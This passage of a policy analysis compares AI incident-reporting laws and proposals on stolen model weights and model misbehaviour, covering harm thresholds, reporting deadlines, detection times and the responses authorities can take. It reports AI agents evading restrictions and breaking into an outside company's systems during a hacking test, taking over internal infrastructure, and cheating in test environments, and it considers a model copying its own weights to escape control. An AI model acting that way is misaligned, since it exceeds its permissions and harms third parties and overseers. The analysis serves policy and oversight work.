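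The last event resembles an April 2026 incident in which a group of outsiders used the restricted Claude Mythos Preview, though not for cyberattacks. The group took no weights, so the clauses on theft do not help much. New York's 2025 text listed "unauthorized use", but the company would have had to find evidence of increased risk, and the group apparently did nothing harmful. Moran's near-miss clause fits well, because the users' lack of bad intent may have been the only thing that prevented harm.

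### Why a harm requirement leaves almost nothing to report

Every answer in the column for the state laws is no, even for a confirmed copy of a complete model. Under the clause on weights, a developer would have to report only if it knew that someone had accessed, altered or copied the weights, that a person had died or been injured, and that the theft had caused the death or injury.

Stolen weights usually lead to injury late, if at all, because a thief needs time to set up hardware and learn what the model can do. A foreign government might use the copy for years to speed up its own research, write malicious software or search intercepted documents without causing any identifiable injury. A criminal who used it to empty bank accounts would not trigger the bodily injury clause either, because the harm would be financial.

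Tracing an injury to the stolen copy is even harder. If criminals shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies, investigators may find signs that the attackers used AI to write their software, but several models could have written it, including some that anyone can download. When a paying customer misuses a model, the developer can search its own records for the conversation, but it has no such records for a stolen copy, which runs on the thief's machines. The thief may also have trained the copy further, so that its answers no longer resemble the original's.

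New York's governor seems to have anticipated part of this problem. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo that would let a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when it reports on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party. That would make the report easier to write, but it would not help the developer decide whether it has to file one.

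Together, the conditions could exclude most thefts from the reporting duty. Suppose, for illustration, that developers confirm four thefts in ten, one stolen copy in ten contributes to an injury, and investigators trace one such injury in ten to the copy. Developers would then report 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.004 of thefts, or one in 250. Without the injury condition, they would report 100 in 250. Even if these guesses were several times too low, the state clause would still cover very few thefts.

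The requirement also keeps the laws' fastest deadline from applying to a theft until someone has been harmed. All three states give a developer 24 hours to alert the authorities when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But under the clause on weights, a theft is not a critical safety incident until it has killed or injured someone. This is hard to reconcile with the legislature's findings in AGORA's text of SB 53, which describe prompt reports as a way to inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks".

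A model that copied its own weights out of the developer's systems might be an exception. The definition of a catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control or commits theft without human oversight, and the $1 billion in lost property can be intangible. If the weights were worth that much, a lawyer could argue that the escape was reportable even if no one was injured. The developer would reply that it still had the original and so had lost nothing. The lawyer's argument does not work if a person stole the weights, because the definition requires the model itself to do the damage.

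Frontier developers in all three states may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, which indirectly limits what they can say after a theft. A company could stay silent about a theft that had hurt nobody, but it would take a legal risk if it publicly praised the security of its weights.

The harm requirement has some merits. Death and injury are easier to recognise than an "increased risk", which New York's 2025 text would have required developers to judge within days, and companies don't have to report false alarms. But these seem to be good reasons for any clear trigger, and confirmed copying of the model weights is just as clear.

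### The Hugging Face breach under each definition

Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face described any theft of weights in July 2026, so the breach falls under the clauses about model behaviour. Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report under the state definition. Only California's law was in force at the time. Three of the four kinds of incident in the definition require actual harm of a type or on a scale that did not occur. The fourth, deception, has three conditions.

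The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls. OpenAI's agents got around restrictions, but that alone is not deception, and the public accounts at the time did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The behaviour must also have occurred outside a test "designed to elicit" it. Arnold and Llerena thought the breach arguably met this condition, because the test measured hacking skill on set tasks and, as far as they knew, was not designed to produce an attack on a real company.

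The remaining condition is that the behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which they considered the hardest to satisfy. The breach injured nobody and cost relatively little, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion. A regulator could answer that the clause concerns risk, not damage. The law's list of catastrophic conduct includes unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control, and the agents arguably did both, though not on a catastrophic scale. That argument is reasonable, but a company that would rather not report could argue just as reasonably that the condition was not met.

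The FRONTIER bill would cover "loss of control" of a model even if no one is injured, but it does not define the phrase. If it means that a developer cannot stop its model, the breach may not qualify, because OpenAI's staff began shutting down the test within hours of the alert that led them to the breach. If it means that a model has gone beyond the limits its developer set, the breach qualifies, but so does every case in which an agent briefly leaves its test environment.

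Moran's list includes circumventing safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to systems. It exempts behaviour that a company elicits solely through a test designed for the purpose, provided the model is not in production deployment. OpenAI could have argued that a hacking test is designed to elicit unauthorised access, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale.

Reportable events in New York's 2025 text included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and critical failures of technical controls. These would have been reportable even without deception by the model, but only if the company saw evidence of increased risk.

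The EU code fits best because it counts cyberattacks as serious breaches, and the models' involvement plainly led to a cyberattack. OpenAI, which had signed the code, mentioned no report to any government in its public account in July. But a report to the AI Office would have been confidential, so this omission is weak evidence that OpenAI made none.

### How broad the trigger should be

Arnold and Llerena conclude from the breach that if companies report only mass casualties and enormous losses, the government learns what it would have learned from the news. Conditions such as deception and increased risk are also a problem, because officials often need the details in the report to decide whether an incident meets them. Companies should therefore have to report model theft and loss of control even if nobody is harmed.

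They would require reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, including surprising events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. They think this category can be wide because the reports under the state laws are so short, and lawmakers could keep the narrow definitions for more demanding duties. They also want an agency to be able to revise the list, since reports of one kind of event become less useful once officials understand it.

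They also warn that if a duty depends on a company's own risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, the company has a reason to do it badly or not at all. This applies to Moran's bill, whose clause on attempts depends on what the developer "reasonably assesses". An official could dispute whether an assessment was reasonable, but only after learning of the attempt some other way.

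One argument for a narrow trigger is that an office that gets thousands of trivial reports may overlook a serious one. The Defense Department's analysts already spend much of their time chasing contractors for missing details. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Even so, they urged the European Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the EU's computing threshold within a few years. Moran's bill instructs the Commerce Department to minimise "undue reporting burden". Reporting also burdens developers, since the staff who write the reports are often the ones handling the incident.

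How serious the problem is depends on how many false alarms each trigger would produce. Suppose there are ten developers and, over five years, ten successful thefts. This is a deliberately high guess, given that nobody has published evidence of even one theft of a frontier model's weights. Eight thefts leave a sign that the developer notices, and two leave none. Each developer also blocks 1,000 crude attempts a year and sees 20 more worrying events, such as a stolen login or an odd transfer, in which nobody copied any weights. Three days of checking clears 95 percent of the worrying events but also wrongly clears one of the eight real thefts. Developers eventually confirm four. If each report takes an official ten hours, and a working year has 1,700, the triggers compare like this:

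| Trigger | Reports in five years | Thefts reported, out of 10 | Reports per theft | Official time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any attempt, even a blocked one | 51,008 | 8 | 6,376 | 60 people |
| A credible sign of theft or attempted theft | 1,008 | 8 | 126 | About one person |
| Reasonable belief after three days of checking | 57 | 7 | 8 | Three weeks a year |
| Confirmed copy | 4 | 4 | 1 | One day a year |
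| Confirmed copy that caused an injury | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 | Almost none |

Requiring reports of blocked attempts is clearly a bad idea, because it adds 50,000 reports and finds no further thefts. Moving the trigger from confirmed copies to reasonable belief looks like the best change, because it finds three more thefts and adds only 53 reports. If there had been one theft instead of ten, the reasonable-belief trigger would produce about 70 reports for each theft it found, but that is only ten reports a year for the whole industry.

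The choice between reasonable belief and a credible sign is closer. A credible sign, the broader trigger, finds one more theft but adds 951 reports. One official could handle the work, and about 12 could do so even with ten times as many false alarms. The calculation also treats each report separately. If three developers each see a stolen login used from the same address, none of them may have reason to suspect more than a nuisance, but an official with all three reports would see a campaign. Finding such patterns is the main reason to require reports of attempts.

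Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports, which companies could anonymise and combine. That would suit the credible signs, which developers could list quarterly, filing individual reports only when they reasonably believe that someone has copied weights. Omitting the company's name would make the reports only slightly less useful. Merging the events into a total would reduce their usefulness more, because a count of stolen logins leaves out the addresses that could be compared.

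Most low-value reports would concern model behaviour. By late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of model behaviour. If a broad reading of "loss of control" made 20,000 of them reportable and each took ten hours to handle, they would occupy nearly 120 officials for a year. A sensible law could therefore use a broad reporting trigger for weights and a narrower one for behaviour. For behaviour, it could require a report when a model enters or interferes with someone else's system without permission. That would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, Claude's break-ins during its own hacking tests and the false tip to the Philadelphia police, but not a model that cheated inside its own test environment.

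It would also have left out the scanning of OpenAI's research network in June and the agents' takeover of its internal software store in early July, which were among the best warnings anyone had. Those events belong in the quarterly list.

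## When the clock starts and how long theft goes unnoticed

The AI rules give developers that must report a theft between 72 hours and 15 days to do so, but they differ on when that period begins. The starting point usually makes a larger difference than the length of the period.

### The deadlines

| Text | Time for the report | The clock starts when the developer | Faster notice | Later reports |
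|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | discovers the incident | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Optional |
| New York | 72 hours | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to believe it | As in California | Optional |
| Illinois | 72 hours | learns enough to believe an incident has occurred | As in California | Optional in a Senate draft |
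| FRONTIER bill, July 2026 | 72 hours | learns enough to believe an incident has occurred | As in California | Optional |
| Moran's bill | 7 days, or less if the Commerce Department chooses | knows or reasonably believes that an event has occurred | For an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, with no time stated | Required |
| EU code of practice | 5 days for stolen weights | becomes aware of its model's involvement | None | Every four weeks, then a final report |

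California's clause allows the most time to report. Kodama and Chen (2026) quote it in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies. New York kept its 72-hour deadline when it brought much of its law into line with California's, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Illinois requires reports to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to the firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The White House's only deadline is "immediately".

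In the European Commission text, the EU code's deadlines depend on the type of harm: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the copying of weights, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Oddly, the deadline for weight theft is shorter than the one for a death, probably because the AI Act already had limits of two, ten and 15 days for incidents with high-risk AI systems, and the code's drafters added a tier for security breaches.

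### Four ways to start a clock

On 10 May, an analyst notices the spike in outgoing traffic from the hypothetical theft of 1 March. By 13 May, the security team has found that the transfer matches the size of the company's newest model and that no employee can account for it. The company hires a forensic firm, which confirms the theft on 2 June. The table gives the last day to report under each rule. It assumes that every rule covers a theft that has injured nobody, although the state laws do not.

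| Deadline and starting point | Clock starts | Last day to report | Days since the copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours from reasonable belief | 13 May | 16 May | 76 |
| 5 days from awareness or likely suspicion | 13 May | 18 May | 78 |
| 7 days from reasonable belief | 13 May | 20 May | 80 |
| 15 days from discovery, if suspicion counts as discovery | 13 May | 28 May | 88 |
| 72 hours from determination | 2 June | 5 June | 96 |
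| 15 days from discovery, if only certainty counts | 2 June | 17 June | 108 |

If a developer determines that a theft occurred 20 days after first suspecting and reasonably believing it, a three-day deadline that starts at determination expires eight days after a 15-day deadline that starts at suspicion. Shortening Moran's seven-day deadline to three days would bring the report forward by four days, while starting the deadline at reasonable belief instead of determination would bring it forward by 20.

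California's reporting deadline runs from *discovery*, which the law does not define. A company can discover a suspicious transfer, a probable theft and a proven theft on three different dates. Some defense contractors, whose 72-hour deadline also runs from discovery, have counted from the end of their internal review.

A *determination* is a decision the company makes, so a slow investigation postpones the deadline without anyone breaking a rule. For example, the forensic firm might wait a week for access, the lawyers might ask for another draft, or the committee that has to approve the finding might meet only once a month. Some investigations never reach a finding because the intruder wiped the records or the company had already deleted them, and in those cases the clock never starts.

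*Knowledge* alone is nearly as demanding a trigger as determination. Moran's bill avoids this problem by starting the clock at knowledge or reasonable belief, whichever comes first.

The exact wording of a reasonable-belief standard can affect when the clock starts. Under the FRONTIER bill, as printed by the U.S. House of Representatives, the 72 hours begin when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". That test depends on the facts, so a company cannot delay the deadline by declining to draw the obvious conclusion. Moran's bill, also from the House, applies when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something happened, which could mean that the company must actually hold the belief. A developer that had strong evidence but avoided drawing a conclusion from it would be late under the FRONTIER bill but could argue that it was on time under Moran's.

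Under the EU code, the clock starts only when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. This condition matters more for attacks by a model than for stolen weights, because someone must first identify the attacking model. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach only on 20 July, so its five days would probably have run to 25 July, after OpenAI had gone public. When someone steals weights, the model's involvement is obvious as soon as the company suspects what the thief took.

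The final wording of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to report within 72 hours "from a determination" that an incident has occurred, or within 72 hours of learning facts that establish a reasonable belief that one has. If the determination comes 20 days after the developer learns those facts, the developer could argue that meeting either deadline is enough, and wait for the determination. An official would reply that the earlier deadline applies.

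Each reading makes part of the clause redundant. If the developer can choose, the words about reasonable belief add nothing. If the earlier limit governs, the words about determination add little, because a company normally has grounds to believe something before it determines it. The official's reading fits the Act's purpose better, since the legislature found timely reporting essential, and a court would probably prefer it. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act and could settle the question. Illinois and the FRONTIER bill avoided the ambiguity by leaving out determination.

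None of these texts settles whose knowledge counts. Courts usually treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the company, so the analyst's findings would probably start the clock even if she had not yet told an executive. That could be harsh on a large developer, where one team may see a clue that nobody understands for weeks, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach.

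A reasonable-belief standard also makes it easy to judge a company unfairly in hindsight. A spike that an analyst sensibly put down to a backup on 10 May will look damning once everyone knows about the theft. A company can protect itself with little effort by recording what it knew on each date and why it did or did not suspect a theft. A law could also require developers to report any large transfer they cannot explain within, say, ten days, whatever they believe about it, so that they would gain nothing by investigating slowly.

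Officials would struggle to enforce most of these deadlines because the short reports due in New York and Illinois, and under the FRONTIER bill as written, include the date of the incident but not the date the clock started. An office that received a report on 5 June about a theft on 1 March could not tell whether the developer was three days or three weeks late. Moran's bill would require the date, or approximate period, of discovery. GAO could measure how late defense contractors were only because their reports included a discovery date. The states could fix this by adding a line to their forms for the date the clock started.

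### Copying takes hours and detection takes weeks or months

The time needed to copy a model is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

| Speed of the connection | Time to copy one terabyte |
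|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

A trillion weights is a rough guess, since the leading developers do not publish the size of their models, and storing each weight in two bytes would double every figure. Either way, a fast copy would finish before most companies could meet to discuss it.

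Detection takes far longer. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident response company Mandiant, reports a median of 14 days between intrusion and detection (the "dwell time") in cases the company investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases of North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities and so start with legitimate access. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy the terabyte about 1,300 times in 122 days.

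The 122-day figure is a better guide to how long weight theft goes unnoticed than the overall median, which includes ransomware, where the attacker wants the victim to know. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), attackers themselves announced 44 percent of ransomware intrusions, whereas a spy who has copied a model has no reason to announce the theft. Across all cases, organisations found the first evidence themselves 52 percent of the time, outsiders told them in 34 percent, and attackers did so in 14 percent. If the outsider is a government agency, the government learns little from the organisation's later report.

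These figures could understate or overstate how long a weight theft would go unnoticed. Mandiant can count only intrusions that were eventually detected, so the true typical stay is probably longer. But dwell time starts at the break-in, and an intruder may need weeks to reach the weights. If a spy takes 60 days to reach and copy them, a 122-day stay leaves 62 days between the copying and its detection. Frontier developers may also watch their networks more closely than Mandiant's average client does. There are no published figures for thefts of frontier weights.

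If a company detects a theft 122 days after the weights were copied and spends three days checking before the clock starts, a 15-day deadline requires a report by day 140 and a 72-hour deadline requires one by day 128, about 9 percent sooner. If the company detects the theft after 14 days, the deadlines fall on day 32 and day 20, so the shorter one brings the report more than a third sooner. A strict deadline therefore matters most when a developer already detects thefts quickly.

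A 72-hour deadline will rarely stop the copying, but it can shorten the time in which the thief uses the model while nobody outside the developer is looking for it. Twelve days of such use might be valuable to a thief who is preparing an attack with the model, but they matter much less to a foreign laboratory that plans to study the weights for years.

Better records would probably save more time than a shorter deadline. Intrusions with one espionage tool, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average, while many companies delete their logs after 90. Without those logs, investigators cannot work out how the intruder got in and may be unable to show what the intruder took. At the median of 122 days, a company with 90-day logs has already lost its record of the break-in and possibly of the copying. It would have trouble forming a reasonable belief about what happened, let alone making a determination.

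Kutscher advises companies to keep logs well beyond 90 days, but none of the three state laws requires it. Companies that signed the EU code promise to keep their documentation of an incident for at least five years, but the code acknowledges that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company becomes aware of the incident. Requiring companies to keep records for two years of who read the weight files and how much data left the network would address that problem, and it would cost very little compared with a training run.

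### When a quick report can still limit the loss

A developer can slow a theft by capping the rate at which data leaves the systems that hold its weights, and Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to do so. Under a cap of 10 megabits per second, a terabyte takes about nine days to leave, which gives the company a fair chance of noticing before the copy is complete. The company would then cut the connection without waiting for an official. A report helps if the company cannot find how the data is leaving, or if an agency recognises the receiving address from another victim.

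Perhaps more often, the intruder has finished copying one model and is still inside the developer's systems. Leading developers now release new models every few weeks, so the next set of weights may be more valuable than the last. Mandiant found espionage groups hiding in network equipment that ordinary security software does not monitor, using tools that survive a restart and routinely survive attempts to remove them. A developer may therefore be wrong to believe it has removed such a group. An agency that has seen the same group elsewhere may know where else to look, and its help is more useful on the third day than on the fifteenth.

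The intruder may also have access to other developers' systems. Mandiant describes attackers who steal keys from a software supplier and then use them to enter its customers' systems. If two AI developers share that supplier, a prompt report from one could prevent a theft from the other. Hours also matter when a departing employee has copied the weights onto a drive and is about to leave the country.

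The fast-notice clauses fit these cases badly. The 24-hour limit in the state laws and the FRONTIER bill applies only when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and an intruder waiting for the next model poses no such risk. Moran's bill would require faster reports of any "imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm", which could cover a continuing theft, but the Commerce Department would set the deadline. A better test for the shortest deadline would be whether the thief still has access. The nuclear rules are roughly similar, requiring the fastest call only for an attack that is under way or about to start.

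### A short notice first, and the full account later

Staged reporting is the usual answer to the complaint that deadlines distract incident responders. In the hypothetical theft, the notice on 16 May would need only a few sentences. The company would state that it believes someone copied the weights of a named model around 1 March, that it formed this belief on 13 May, and that it does not know who was responsible or whether the intruder has gone. It would also name a contact available by telephone at any hour. A lawyer or an incident manager could write this in half an hour, without taking an analyst away from the network.

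The EU code sets out the most complete reporting process. A company's initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the evidence that it was involved, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company can report the root cause later. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, explains that a company need only report what it knows but must record what is missing. Until the incident is resolved, the company updates the report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

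Under that schedule, the company in the example would file by 18 May and update its report by 15 June and 13 July. If it resolved the incident on 20 July, its final report would be due by 18 September. It could delay the final report by declaring the incident unresolved, but it would gain little because it would have to keep sending updates.

American lawmakers have mostly required a first report but not follow-ups. New York's law and the FRONTIER bill let a developer amend its report but do not require it to, and a state Senate draft of the Illinois law did the same. Few defense contractors send follow-ups, and there is little reason to expect AI developers to be more forthcoming about a theft. Moran's bill would require later reports but sets no interval, so a developer could stay silent indefinitely if it had learned nothing new or chose to believe it hadn't. Adding the EU's four-week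 rule to the bill would fix that.

Staged reporting risks premature notices, since some suspicious transfers will turn out to be backups. That risk is tolerable if a company can withdraw a mistaken report, as nuclear operators can. The state laws and the FRONTIER bill provide for amending reports but do not mention withdrawing them.

Follow-up questions are a harder problem than the notice itself. A short form takes little time, but if an official responds with 30 questions that evening, and officials in two other states follow, the security team could be occupied for days. The rule should therefore limit the authority as well as the developer. Until the first update is due, officials could ask only questions whose answers might protect someone else, such as which supplier's software the intruder came through.

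## What an authority can do with a report of stolen weights

In the hypothetical theft, the developer's notice arrives on 16 May, 76 days after someone copied the weights. By then the copy could be on a rented server abroad or a drive in somebody's desk. The notice may go to a state emergency agency, a financial regulator or the European Commission. None of them can arrest a thief or seize a server, so the most useful thing they can do is pass the report quickly to someone who can.

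### The offices that receive reports

| Recipient | What it can require from the developer afterwards | Where it may send the report |
|---|---|---|
| California: Office of Emergency Services | Nothing more | Governor, legislature, state agencies, federal government |
| New York: an office in the Department of Financial Services | Whatever its rules add | Other government bodies |
| Illinois: emergency agency and attorney general | Nothing more, in a Senate draft | As in California |
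| FRONTIER bill, July 2026: Under Secretary of Commerce | Further details, by regulation | State attorneys general who opt in |
| Moran's bill: Secretary of Commerce | Records and testimony | Federal agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement |
| EU: AI Office | Information, fixes or withdrawal of the model | Foreign authorities, under a confidentiality agreement |

Arnold and Llerena argue that information is only as valuable as the actions it informs, and that leaving a report with a state agency of limited authority brings the burden of reporting without most of the benefit. California is better placed than this suggests, because the web page for its reporting portal, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, belongs to a state centre where the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security have seats under state law. A report could therefore reach a federal agent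 the same morning.

In the text of SB 53 archived by AGORA, the office that receives reports "may" transmit them but does not have to. When it does, it must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. That caution makes sense for a report about a model's odd behaviour, but after a theft by a foreign intelligence service, not telling the FBI is usually the larger risk.

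New York gave the job to a financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services. The department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so it is familiar with intrusion reports. Large developers will pay the running costs of its new office. Illinois gave the job to an emergency agency that is also the state's homeland security office. A Senate draft of the Illinois law, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, would also charge large developers for the cost.

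The reporting clauses in these laws do not mention security clearances. If the FBI knew that a foreign intelligence service had the weights, it could not share classified evidence with an uncleared state official, so the state office might never learn what came of the report it received. The Department of Homeland Security can sponsor clearances for state officials, and some already hold them.

The Commerce Department has more resources. Its export control bureau employs criminal investigators, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models. The July FRONTIER bill, however, would send reports to a new Under Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a LessWrong post, points out that the bill creates this office in a single line of its definitions, without a budget or hiring authority. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year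 for three years and let CAISI pay technical experts more than the usual government pay scale allows.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has had the power to demand information from a model's provider and to require fixes or the model's withdrawal from the European market. The member states keep police powers. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets European authorities share incident information with governments that have signed a confidentiality agreement. The US government might therefore learn from the EU about a theft in San Francisco that no American AI law required the company to report.

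Once its final rule takes effect, CIRCIA will require CISA to pass incident reports to the relevant federal agencies within 24 hours. The state laws and Moran's bill permit sharing but do not require it. Requiring the offices that receive reports of stolen weights to forward them to the FBI within a day would probably help more than giving those offices new powers.

### The first hours

The developer can cut off the intruder itself, but an authority can preserve evidence faster. Under the Stored Communications Act, a government agency can tell a cloud or internet provider to preserve a customer's records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, without going to a judge first. The Act's definition of a government agency includes state agencies, so a state emergency office could arguably send such a request itself. The request saves a copy of the records but does not stop the customer from using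 the server.

It also works only if the records still exist. If the provider that hosted the receiving server deletes connection logs after 90 days, the logs from 1 March disappear on 30 May. A notice on 16 May, the last day under a 72-hour deadline that starts at reasonable belief, leaves two weeks to save them. A notice on 28 May, the last day under California's 15-day limit if suspicion counts as discovery, leaves two days. If the clock starts only once the developer is certain, the notice may not arrive until June, after the logs are gone. This may be the best practical argument for a short deadline when a theft has gone unnoticed for weeks.

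Investigators need a warrant and an address to seize a stolen copy of the weights. In July 2019 a stranger emailed the bank Capital One to say that its customers' data seemed to be on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The bank confirmed the theft two days later, and within 12 days of the email the FBI had arrested a former Amazon employee in Seattle and seized devices holding a copy of the data. The thief had copied the data about four months earlier. The case was unusually easy because the GitHub page included the thief's full name.

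A US warrant can reach data that an American cloud company stores abroad. To get data from a foreign company's server, the FBI needs help from foreign police. Police forces run a 24-hour network of contacts who can have evidence preserved, but formal requests for the evidence itself are much slower. A White House review group found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests from other countries.

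Investigators sometimes choose to wait before seizing a server. The FBI secretly entered the network of the Hive ransomware gang in late July 2022 and gave victims the keys to unlock their files. It did not seize the gang's servers, working with German and Dutch police, until January 2023. A team that found stolen weights on a server would have a similar choice. Watching the server could reveal who was using the model, but would leave them free to keep using it.

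The FBI can also act remotely on machines that belong to other victims. Since December 2016 a single federal judge has been able to authorise remote searches when a hacker has damaged computers in five or more judicial districts, or when technology conceals a computer's location. In March 2021 Microsoft disclosed that hackers were exploiting flaws in its Exchange email software and leaving behind small programs that let them return. On 9 April, 38 days after the disclosure, a court allowed the FBI to delete those programs from hundreds of American computers without asking the owners first. A judge might let the FBI delete stolen weights in the same way, but the FBI would have to find them first. That would be harder, because the Exchange programs were in predictable places on machines connected to the internet, and a careful thief would not keep a model there.

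### The first days

The SolarWinds intrusion shows how quickly a voluntary report can spread, and how long the slower responses take:

- On 8 December 2020 the security firm FireEye announced that hackers had stolen the tools it used to test its customers' defenses. It had begun investigating after someone registered an unfamiliar phone to an employee's account. On the same day it published more than 300 countermeasures, so that others could recognise or block the stolen tools.
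- On 13 December FireEye reported that the hackers had entered through updates to SolarWinds software. That night CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the affected product by noon the next day.
- Within days, Microsoft and its partners took over a web domain that the hackers had used to control infected machines.
- On 5 January 2021 US agencies said that the hackers were probably Russian.
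- On 15 April the White House named Russia's foreign intelligence service and the Treasury imposed sanctions.

CISA's order came within hours, but its power to issue emergency directives, under a 2014 law on federal information security, covers only federal civilian agencies. If a thief reached one AI developer's weights through a supplier shared with three others, CISA could advise the others to disconnect the supplier but could not make them do it. A warning would probably be enough, because developers have strong reasons to fix a weakness that has just let someone steal a rival's model. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in its software within a day in July 2026.

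A warning to cloud providers is harder to use. The developer could give them a fingerprint of the stolen file, a short code calculated from its contents, but the fingerprint no longer matches if the thief changes a single weight or encrypts the file. Most providers also do not search their customers' storage. They might do better to look for a new customer who uploads about a terabyte and immediately rents the chips needed to run a large model, but plenty of honest customers do the same with published models.

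If a thief offers the model online, a court can order the seizure of the site's domain. On 25 May 2021, Russian hackers began sending emails that imitated the US aid agency USAID, and by 28 May the Justice Department had seized two of their domains under court orders. But the thief loses only the address and can open another site the same day.

Meta's response to the LLaMA leak is the nearest precedent for cases where a thief publishes the weights. The weights appeared on 3 March 2023. Three days later Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies, and Hugging Face did. On 20 March Meta sent GitHub a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act about a program that downloaded the weights from elsewhere, and GitHub removed the program the next day. The weights still remained available through file-sharing networks, which have no central operator to receive a notice. A thief could also dispute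 such a notice, because it is unsettled whether anyone owns copyright in weights, which a computer calculates.

The most widely useful warning an authority can give is about what the stolen model can do. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind the most dangerous of them in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, and the group released that tool a month later. In May criminals used it in WannaCry, a ransomware attack that reached around 150 countries. The fix protected organisations that had installed it, but many had not.

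A stolen model is harder to describe in a warning than a stolen hacking tool, which usually exploits a known flaw and leaves recognisable traces. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An official would therefore depend on the developer's own tests. But the developer still has the original model, and could run it on widely used software to find the flaws that the thief's copy would find. If the theft were reported promptly, the software's makers might be able to start fixing those flaws before the thief found them.

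### Weeks and months

Formal attribution of the SolarWinds attack took four months, even though several intelligence agencies worked on it and could compare many victims. A theft from one developer would give investigators fewer traces. Attribution still matters, because governments can't indict or sanction a thief they haven't identified.

Indictments work best against people the authorities can arrest. In December 2023 Google questioned an engineer, Linwei Ding, about an upload of company files to a personal account. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, a grand jury indicted him that March, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The files described the chips and software of Google's AI data centres. An indictment of foreign intelligence officers mostly prevents them from travelling. About two and a half years after the 2017 theft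 of personal data from the credit agency Equifax became public, the United States charged four members of the Chinese military, and none has stood trial.

The Treasury can freeze a foreign thief's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with the thief. A law from January 2023 allows sanctions on foreigners who profit from stolen American trade secrets, and it could be used against a company that bought a stolen model. In February 2026 the Treasury took similar measures against Operation Zero, a Russian broker that had bought hacking tools a manager at an American defense contractor began stealing in 2022.

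Export controls can also restrict the equipment a thief needs. The American chipmaker Micron accused former employees of taking its designs to a Taiwanese company that was developing memory chips for Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese manufacturer. In October 2018, more than two years after the alleged theft, the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying Jinhua without a licence. Jinhua still had whatever designs it had received, but its factory stalled within months because it depended on American machines. A US judge acquitted Jinhua of the theft in 2024, years after the factory stalled.

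This approach only partly fits stolen weights. A one-terabyte model would fit on a single server with eight chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory. The Commerce Department cannot realistically keep one server from a foreign government, or even from a well-funded criminal. Selling the model to millions of people or running thousands of copies to speed up research would take far more chips. Chip restrictions could limit those uses, but only slowly, and only if the buyer did not already have enough chips.

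The department has used export controls on models themselves. According to Roll Call, in June 2026 it temporarily blocked access to new models from Anthropic. A rule from January 2025, which the Trump administration withdrew that May, would also have required a licence to send some unpublished weights abroad. These powers depend on companies obeying the department, so they would not stop a thief, though exporting weights without a required licence would add a charge to an indictment.

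### Why nobody can recall every copy

Police who find a stolen copy cannot show that it is the only one, which limits every response that aims to recover the weights. A thief can copy a terabyte to a pocket-sized drive without leaving a trace on a server that police later seize. If the thief has not altered the server's logs, they might show that it sent nothing out over the network, but they would not show who had plugged in a drive.

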